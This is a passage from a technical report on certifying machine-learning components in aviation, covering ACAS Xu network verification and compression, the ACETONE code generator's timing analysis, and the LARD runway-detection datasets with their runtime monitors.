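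Suppose such a network estimates a cost of 2 for "weak right" and 5 for the next best advisory at the centre of a box. Within a distance r of the centre, the first cost can rise to at most 2 + r and the second can fall to no less than 5 − r. "Weak right" therefore has the lowest cost as long as 2 + r < 5 − r, which means r < 1.5. If the corners of the box are 1.2 from the centre, a single run of the network is enough to prove that "weak right" has the lowest cost throughout the box, which is robustness in the white paper's local sense. With a bound of 10 instead of 1, the proof would hold only within 0.15 of the centre and would not cover the corners.

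ANITI's 2023 slides from Pagetti's research chair compare four kinds of network. "Adversarially trained" means that training included inputs altered to provoke errors. "Corner" is the slides' own label, which they don't define.

| Network | Fixed speeds: time | Fixed speeds: boxes proved | Varying speeds: time | Varying speeds: boxes proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 days | 84% | over a year | not given |
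| Adversarially trained | 17 hours | 94% | 29 days | 93.4% |
| Corner | 32 hours | 90% | over a month | not given |
| Deel-Lip | 26 minutes | 92% | 3 days | 92.9% |

The Deel-Lip network was almost 40 times faster to verify than the adversarially trained one at fixed speeds, though slightly fewer boxes were proved. This looks like a good tradeoff because the extra failures come to about 6,000 boxes, or 145 kB at 24 bytes each, and engineers must repeat the verification every time they retrain the network.

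The 2023 rates come from a separate run and differ from those of 2021. For the original networks, 84 per cent of boxes passed in 2023, compared with about 87 per cent in 2021, a rate inferred from the storage figure. The running times also differ. A different time limit could explain this, because a box that the solver leaves undecided counts as a failure. The gap between the runs is wider for the newer networks, but their training also differed. The 2023 percentages therefore shouldn't replace the earlier ones or be averaged with them.

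The results for varying speeds also show that the safety net can become large. With Deel-Lip, about 2.6 million boxes failed. A five-dimensional box needs ten numbers, or 40 bytes, so storing the coordinates would take about 104 MB, more than 40 times the size of the original networks' weights. A map with one bit for each of the 36.8 million boxes would instead take 4.6 MB, before adding the table entries. Boniol and colleagues cite an estimate of about 65 MB for the networks and safety net together, with one of the table's parameters fixed.

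### The argument for certification

An applicant would still have to persuade an authority that the hybrid system is acceptable. Damour and colleagues set out their reasoning as an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence. It has about 120 elements and addresses the objectives of ARP4754A, the standard for developing aircraft systems. Each claim rests on smaller claims or on evidence, with explicit reasons why these support the claim and why that reasoning should be trusted. The notation can also include "defeaters", circumstances in which the conclusion could be false.

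The central argument relies on the tables being part of an approved industry standard. If the tables define correct behaviour, the designers have to show that the hybrid system gives the same advisories as the tables. They prove this for each box where the system uses the network, and in the remaining boxes the system uses the table itself.

The paper raises, as a defeater to its own argument, the concern that agreement with standard data may not be enough because nobody can trace how a network reaches its answers. It responds with simulations that compare the hybrid system with the original tables over whole encounters. These add some assurance, but they can sample only some of the possible encounters.

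A sequel by Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, turns the reasoning into reusable patterns and matches them to objectives in the draft of ED-324/ARP6983, the upcoming aviation guidance on machine learning. The five authors, again including Pagetti, warn that this is their own reading of an unfinished draft and that parts may have to change. The paper gives a worked example of how an applicant could argue, but no authority has accepted the argument.

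### What the method depends on

The tables give a correct answer for every input, which few applications of machine learning have. A camera-based landing system, for example, has no table of right answers for every possible image, so its designers cannot find all the failures in advance and store them. Even for drones, the method depends on keeping the existing tables as the reference. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy*, a 2024 concept paper, proposes learning a better avoidance policy that takes several aircraft into account. Such a policy would have to differ from the tables, so agreement with them could no longer serve as proof of safety.

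The tables may not be an ideal reference either. Boniol and colleagues checked them against ten properties that earlier researchers had formulated for the networks, and four of the ten failed for at least one table. One of the four, which requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, failed for two of the five tables. The tables may have faults, or the properties may have been too simple. A hybrid system that copies the tables perfectly will also copy any faults in them.

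Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center extended the hybrid design in August 2026, publishing an open version for simplified horizontal and vertical systems. They ran the networks on every point of the table's grid and stored a correction for each wrong answer, so they did not need a solver. The horizontal version takes 4.76 MiB, and its networks are right at 99.65 per cent of points. The vertical version takes 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it stored corrections, although its networks are right at 97.77 per cent of points. They estimate that more compact storage would reduce this to about 20 MiB. They caution that these sizes do not predict those of a real product, because the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 in the simplified one.

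Their guarantee holds at the grid points, and their system rounds every real situation to the nearest one. This is faithful to ACAS Xu if ACAS Xu also uses the nearest point, as Boniol and colleagues say. Christensen and colleagues say instead that the original tables interpolate between neighbouring costs. If so, checking the grid alone would miss some behaviour, and the box method of 2021 gives stronger evidence.

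### Compressing the tables without a network

Boniol and colleagues, from ONERA and the Toulouse aerospace school ISAE-SUPAERO, found a way to shrink the tables without introducing errors. They write each situation as 30 binary digits and build a diagram that reaches an advisory through a series of yes-or-no questions about those digits. Where two branches continue identically, the diagram stores the continuation once. They number the values so that neighbouring ones have nearly the same digits, which creates more identical branches because neighbouring situations usually call for the same manoeuvre. Reordering the questions cut one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

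The five diagrams take between 1.8 and 2.8 MB each, about 12 MB in total, and give the same advisory as the tables for every state. On one embedded board, the diagram took 3 microseconds on average and the networks took 199. Part of the memory saving comes from dropping the costs and keeping only the best advisory. The paper estimates that a fair comparison would start from about 94 MB a table instead of 944 MB, which would still make the diagrams more than thirty times smaller.

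The diagrams handle only one intruder because they leave out the costs, which ACAS Xu combines across intruders before choosing an advisory. The hybrid design's networks do estimate costs, but its proof covers only the final advisory against one intruder, so it doesn't establish that the combined costs would lead to the right choice against several.

For a single intruder, the exact diagrams seem to be a better replacement for the tables than the networks with their safety net, because they are smaller and involve no approximation that has to be justified. The hybrid work is still useful as a trial of how to argue for a learned component.

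### Running a network on an aircraft computer

A proof about a trained network is useful only if the program on the aircraft computes the same function in time. Pagetti's CertifAI chair, rather than DEEL, produced ACETONE, a program that turns a trained network into plain C code. DEEL made embeddability one of its research axes in its second phase.

*ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) generates code designed to meet two needs of DO-178C, the aviation software standard. An engineer must be able to trace the code back to a description of the network and calculate the code's worst-case execution time (WCET). ACETONE reads the description layer by layer and writes each layer as a separate set of loops, with the weights as constants. ANITI reports that the code's outputs differ from those of the training software by about one part in a million. ONERA's public *ACETONE*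 repository includes a test that repeats this comparison on 1,000 inputs for an ACAS Xu network.

The developers compared ACETONE with two other code generators, Keras2C and uTVM, on a 2021 ACAS Xu network and two small image-recognition networks, LeNet-5 and CifarNet. The figures are in millions of processor cycles.

| Generator | ACAS Xu: measured | ACAS Xu: WCET | LeNet-5: measured | LeNet-5: WCET | CifarNet: measured | CifarNet: WCET |
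|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACETONE | 0.53 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 166 | 233 | 3,019 |
| Keras2C | 1.10 | 36.8 | 25.8 | 1,160 | 642 | 97,959 |
| uTVM | 0.68 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 113 | 194 | 3,216 |

The measured times come from an ARM Cortex-A15 processor, but the WCETs were calculated for a much simpler ARM chip, the lpc2138, because the analysis tool, OTAWA, does not support the Cortex-A15. Each set of figures can therefore be used only to rank the generators. The ratio of 6.1 to 0.53, about 11, does not measure how much longer the worst case takes than the normal one.

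On that basis, ACETONE and uTVM are close. ACETONE does better on the ACAS Xu network, while uTVM has faster measured times on both image networks. Keras2C does badly in the WCET analysis because its code picks the function for each layer while the program runs, so OTAWA must count every call as a call to the slowest layer of that type. For CifarNet, this makes the bound 32 times that of ACETONE, which can make the program very hard to justify to an authority even if it runs acceptably in tests.

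The ACAS Xu network runs well within its time limit. The lpc2138 runs at up to 60 million cycles a second, so even 6.1 million cycles take about a tenth of a second, and the system needs only one decision a second. Networks that process images need far more computation, which is one reason for spreading the work over several processor cores.

*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of ACETONE that generates code for multi-core processors. Before generating the code, it assigns each layer to a core and schedules when it will run, based on which layers need the results of others and how long data take to pass between cores. It may run the same layer on two cores if repeating the calculation is quicker than sending the result. It then generates a separate C function for each core, which uses flags in shared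 memory to wait until its data are ready.

Using four cores reduced the calculated WCET of an image network with parallel branches by 8 per cent, from 29.0 to 26.8 billion cycles. The gain is small because two early layers that run one after the other account for over 80 per cent of the work. In the parallel part, the WCET fell by 46 per cent. Measurements on a four-core Cortex-A15 board also showed an overall gain of 8 per cent, but a gain of only 31 per cent in the parallel part, where cores sometimes waited for one another.

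Cores that share memory can also delay each other when they use it at the same time. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues assumed that a margin added to every WCET would cover this interference, and did not analyse it. An applicant would have to justify that margin for the actual processor, and would need an analysis tool that supports it.

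## What does it take to justify a camera-based landing function?

A camera-based landing function works out an aircraft's position from pictures of the runway. Airliners can already land automatically, but the equipment is costly to install and maintain and reduces the number of landings an airport can handle, so crews use it only in bad weather. Airbus, ONERA and other members of DEEL studied a camera as an additional aid, partly because a future airliner with one pilot would need more help on the final approach.

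Their design has three stages, which they adapted from the company Daedalean. First, a neural network draws a rectangle, the bounding box, around the runway in an image from a nose camera. The second stage locates the runway's four corners in the image cropped to that box. The third uses ordinary geometry to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation from the corners. DEEL's published work on landing deals almost entirely with the first stage, where a mistake can cause errors in the other two.

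Unlike ACAS Xu, a landing camera has no table of right answers, so engineers have to rely on example images. Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) point out in *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* that if people can specify a behaviour only through examples, the dataset becomes part or all of the specification. They also note that completeness means something different for such a dataset. Anyone can check that a navigation database contains every runway in France, but a collection of runway pictures can only be a sample, so its completeness has to be judged statistically.

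### The first LARD dataset

Airbus, ONERA, the engineering company Scalian and IRT Saint Exupéry released the LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) dataset in 2023 because they knew of no open set of images showing runways from an approaching aircraft. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere et al., 2025), a revised version of the original paper, describes the dataset. Two of its seven authors, Léo Féliers and Claire Pagetti, are from ONERA. ANITI presents the dataset as a collaboration between Pagetti's CertifAI chair and DEEL's certification workgroup.

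The dataset starts from a "generic landing approach cone" defined by six parameters. Three give the aircraft's position relative to the aiming point, a marked spot 300 metres beyond the start of the runway. The aircraft must be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles away (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres), within 4 degrees of the centreline, and on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. The other three give its orientation. The nose points between level and 8 degrees down (pitch), the wings tilt by at most 10 degrees (roll), and the heading differs from the runway's by at most 10 degrees (yaw).

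The training set contains 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways at 16 airports, all from Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite imagery. Someone marks the corners of each runway once, in geographic coordinates, and a program calculates where they fall in every image. About 450 images per runway was a compromise, because thousands would have been nearly identical, while a few dozen would have meant marking many more runways by hand.

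Only 103 of the 2,315 test images are real. They come from videos of landings, and the team labelled them by hand. The paper gives the number of synthetic test images as 2,221, but the total implies 2,212. Later releases have far more real images. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at 1,800.

### From flight limits to image requirements

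An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. Under the draft guidance ED-324/ARP6983, an applicant should carry the ODD down from the aircraft system to the data. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues tried this on LARD in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024), with Pagetti as the ONERA author.

They began with the approach cone and added three conditions. The runway must have the painted stripes known as a "piano" at its start, it must be fully visible, and the aircraft must be inside the cone of only one runway. They added the last condition because a detector alone can hardly tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on. For the network, the ODD was then every image a camera could capture during such a landing. This definition is correct, but it contains nothing an engineer can check.

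Limits on the aircraft's distance from the runway also limit the runway's size in the image. An object of width W at distance d appears about f × W/d pixels wide, where f depends on the camera. For an image 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, f is about 887 pixels, so a runway 45 metres wide appears about 7 pixels wide at 6,000 metres and about 140 at 280 metres. Limits on pitch similarly restrict how high or low the runway can appear.

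Cappi and colleagues also listed what a person would look for. Primary concepts, such as the runway's shape and main markings, are essential. Secondary ones, such as a control tower or tyre marks, can help, but their absence should not prevent detection. Tertiary ones, such as the colour of nearby vegetation, should make no difference. Engineers could later use explanation methods to see which concepts a trained network relies on, and treat any reliance on vegetation as a bias to remove. The lists are less useful for images taken from several kilometres away, where the markings disappear and a stretch of motorway can look much like a runway.

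Finally, they set four requirements for the data:

| Requirement | Meaning | Check on LARD |
|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | The source can supply data fit for the task | Choice of Google Earth Studio; comparison with real camera images left for later |
| Completeness | The data cover the ODD | Plots of aircraft positions in the cone and of airports around the world |
| Representativeness | Each parameter covers its range with the specified distribution | Comparison of runway position, shape and size in the training and test images |
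| Accuracy | The labels are correct and unambiguous | Automatic calculation of the corner positions |

The first check led the team to restrict the ODD to clear daylight, because Google Earth Studio could not render bad weather or realistic night scenes. This restriction came from the limits of the image tool rather than an operational need, but the restricted function could still be useful, since many accidents in private flying happen while landing in good weather. It remained unclear whether synthetic images could replace real ones at all, and Cappi and colleagues wrote that the method for settling this question did not yet exist.

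The check on representativeness is also weak. The team compared the training set with the test set, which they assumed represented the operational design domain (ODD) faithfully. Nearly all the images in both sets came from the same generator, so the comparison mainly shows that the generator is consistent. It did reveal a shortage of images taken close to the runway.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) later reported a more basic problem. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 LARD training images it compared with the cone, about 64 per cent, were inside it. This is probably because the generator chose positions by adding Gaussian noise to the middle of each parameter's range, which sometimes produced values outside the range. If each of six independent parameters stays within its range 93 per cent of the time, all six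 do so only about 65 per cent of the time. The earlier plots had shown that the images filled the cone, but not how many lay outside it.

### LARD 2.0

In March 2026, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues published *LARD 2.0*, a new version of LARD, as DEEL work. Its ONERA authors are Augustin Fuchs, Sofiane Kraïem and Pagetti. By then, other researchers had used LARD to build a specialised runway detector, test detectors against attacks and study how to explain their decisions. Most of these researchers took the data and the ODD as given.

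Bougacha and colleagues found that the first version of the dataset sampled unrealistic landings, relied on one source of synthetic images, and covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80 per cent of commercial traffic. The old cone also extended to 150 metres short of the aiming point, which is already past the start of the runway, where a forward-facing camera cannot see all four corners. The new cone ends 280 metres before the runway starts.

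The new cone's sideways limit fell from 4 to 3 degrees, but the range of permitted descent angles widened to between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees, so the paper's description of the cone as tighter is only partly true. Roll may now reach 30 degrees far from the runway but must stay within 10 degrees over the last 2.5 kilometres.

The team started with the world's 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 with good enough imagery. Five generators rendered views from the same flight positions: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and the flight simulators X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator. Thirty positions for each of about 980 runways would have given about 147,000 images across the five generators, but the team removed faulty ones, such as views from inside a hillside, leaving about 110,000.

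The same coordinates can correspond to points several metres apart in different generators, which is enough to make a corner label useless. The team therefore placed a virtual camera above each runway end and used a neural network, trained on 500 hand-labelled pictures, to locate the corners. This corrected the labels separately for each generator, but an applicant would now also have to justify the network.

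The new version also has an "extended ODD" for borderline cases, in which at least one parameter is outside its normal range but within twice the limit. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways inside the ODD and another on borderline runways as well.

They scored both with mAP50 (mean average precision at 50 per cent overlap). A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. This is fairly lenient, since a box of the right size can be off by a third of its width and still pass. The evaluator sorts the predictions by the detector's confidence and works down the list, calculating precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true runways found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The mean is taken over types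 of object, and here there is only one.

| Test | Trained inside the ODD only | Trained on borderline cases too |
|---|---|---|
| mAP50, runways inside the ODD | 0.967 | 0.870 |
| mAP50, borderline runways included | 0.908 | 0.967 |
| Borderline runways found, out of 8,178 | 4,632 | 7,808 |

The second detector scores 0.870 on the first test because of false alarms, not because it misses more runways inside the ODD. The test counts only runways inside the ODD as correct, so when the detector also finds a borderline runway next to one of them, the extra box counts as a false alarm. Its score rises to 0.967 when borderline runways also count as correct.

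Which detector is better depends on the rest of the system. The second is more useful if the system must keep detecting the runway even when the aircraft drifts slightly out of the cone. But it also reports more neighbouring runways, so another part of the system must choose which one to land on. The first version of the ODD excluded that problem.

All these scores come from synthetic images in clear daylight. Bougacha and colleagues left night, bad weather and seasonal changes for future work, and did not test the corner and position stages. They cite other work on those stages, including formal verification of networks that locate points on a runway. For DEEL's design, no published result yet shows how an error in the box affects the calculated position of the aircraft.

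### Synthetic and real images

Bougacha and colleagues also trained eleven detectors on different combinations of the five image sources. The one trained on all five did best on average. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, probably because it had learned what that simulator's runways look like. A high score on images from the training simulator is therefore weak evidence that a detector will do well on images from any other source, including a real camera.

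Chigot and colleagues, from Airbus and a federation of ONERA and Toulouse aerospace schools, also used synthetic images from X-Plane. They tested on real photographs, 200 taken by day and 200 at night, from eight airports that were absent from the training data. The scores below are average precision in per cent, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is a stricter measure than mAP50.

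| Training images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, daytime | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 synthetic, half at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |

By day, synthetic images alone did about as well as real ones, but the real training set was weak. It covered only 19 airports, many pictures were nearly alike, and some automatic labels were wrong. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the poor result for X-Plane in LARD 2.0. It is clearer that the mixture did best by day and that synthetic night scenes greatly improved results at night, a condition missing from the real training data. The night score still stayed far below the day score. A test on 200 photographs can reveal a large gap between synthetic and real images, but it is too small to demonstrate the very low error rates that aviation requires.

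### Enclosing the whole runway

A detector with a good mAP50 can also produce boxes that cut off part of the runway. The cropped image may then lack a corner, and the calculated position becomes unreliable when fewer than three corners are visible. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025) therefore counts a detection as correct only if the box also encloses the entire runway. With this added requirement, one detector's score on LARD fell from 96.9 to 0.8 per cent.

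The drop is less serious than it sounds, because missing the edge by a single pixel counts as failure. If each side of a predicted box is equally likely to land just inside or just outside the true edge, and the sides are independent, all four land outside in only 1 case in 16. The obvious remedy is to add a margin around the box, and conformal prediction gives a principled way to set its size.

Zouzou and colleagues used DEEL's Puncc library to calculate a margin for each side of the box. They allowed an overall error rate of 30 per cent, or 7.5 per cent for each side. The average margin was 7 to 12 pixels, depending on the detector and method. The enlarged boxes enclosed the runway in 74 to 77 per cent of cases, and the strict score rose to between 53 and 57 per cent.

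An error rate of 30 per cent is suitable for a demonstration but not for an aircraft. A lower rate needs wider margins, which loosen the crop and make the corners harder to locate precisely. The guarantee also holds only on average, and real landings may differ from the calibration images. The work had DEEL's support, but no author is from ONERA.

### Detecting failure in flight

Since nobody can test every image in advance, a landing system would probably need a runtime monitor, a component that checks the network during flight and rejects outputs it classifies as unsafe. Many monitors, including those in DEEL's Oodeel library, are designed to detect images unlike the training data.

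Pagetti's CertifAI chair questioned that aim. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that detecting unfamiliar images is not the same as detecting wrong answers. When they brightened a set of photographs, for example, a network was still right about 80 per cent of the time, so a monitor that rejected every brightened picture would discard mostly good answers. A monitor that detects only unfamiliar images also misses the mistakes networks make on familiar ones.

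They simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images with two types of network and 27 test sets. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector typically missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors. It did worse on blurred, brightened or deliberately altered images. They then compared six real monitors and found that the best at recognising unfamiliar images was not always the best at catching errors. The test sets were standard collections of small pictures, none of them of runways, but the argument does not depend on the subject of the image.

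Most monitors also need a threshold for rejecting an answer. A follow-up study, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), examines how to choose that threshold. It again evaluates monitors by whether they reject wrong answers and accept right ones.

Dario and colleagues, including Delmas, applied these ideas to LARD. Their first monitor uses position and orientation data from other sensors to check whether the aircraft is inside the approach cone. The second checks whether an image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges are normal for the training set. The third compares the network's internal values with those it produced for correct detections. The small detector they used was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the 2,212 synthetic test images, under a stricter overlap threshold of 0.7. The table is calculated from their results.

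| Monitor | Errors caught | Images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach cone | 23% | 21% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 11% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 41% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors catch nearly half the errors, but rejecting 41 per cent of images at random would catch about 41 per cent of them. The monitors wrongly reject 31 per cent of all images, and the network's results on the images they accept are only slightly more reliable than its results without monitoring. The monitor of unfamiliar images does hardly better than chance, which supports the chair's earlier argument. The monitor of the network's internal behaviour is more selective.

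Some of these rejections come from the test set. LARD contains many images from outside the cone, which the cone monitor is supposed to reject even when the detector is right. The experiment also treated each image separately, whereas a real system could compare successive images during an approach. Dario and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the monitors reject too much for use in a safety-critical system.

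The ranking changed when they degraded the images artificially. In moderate fog, the monitor inside the network caught 22 per cent of the detector's errors. The monitor of unfamiliar images caught 76 per cent, but it rejected 79 per cent of all images. This is acceptable for fog, because the ODD allows only clear daylight. Its response to slight sensor noise is harder to excuse, because it rejected almost every image although the detector was still right on 68 per cent of them.
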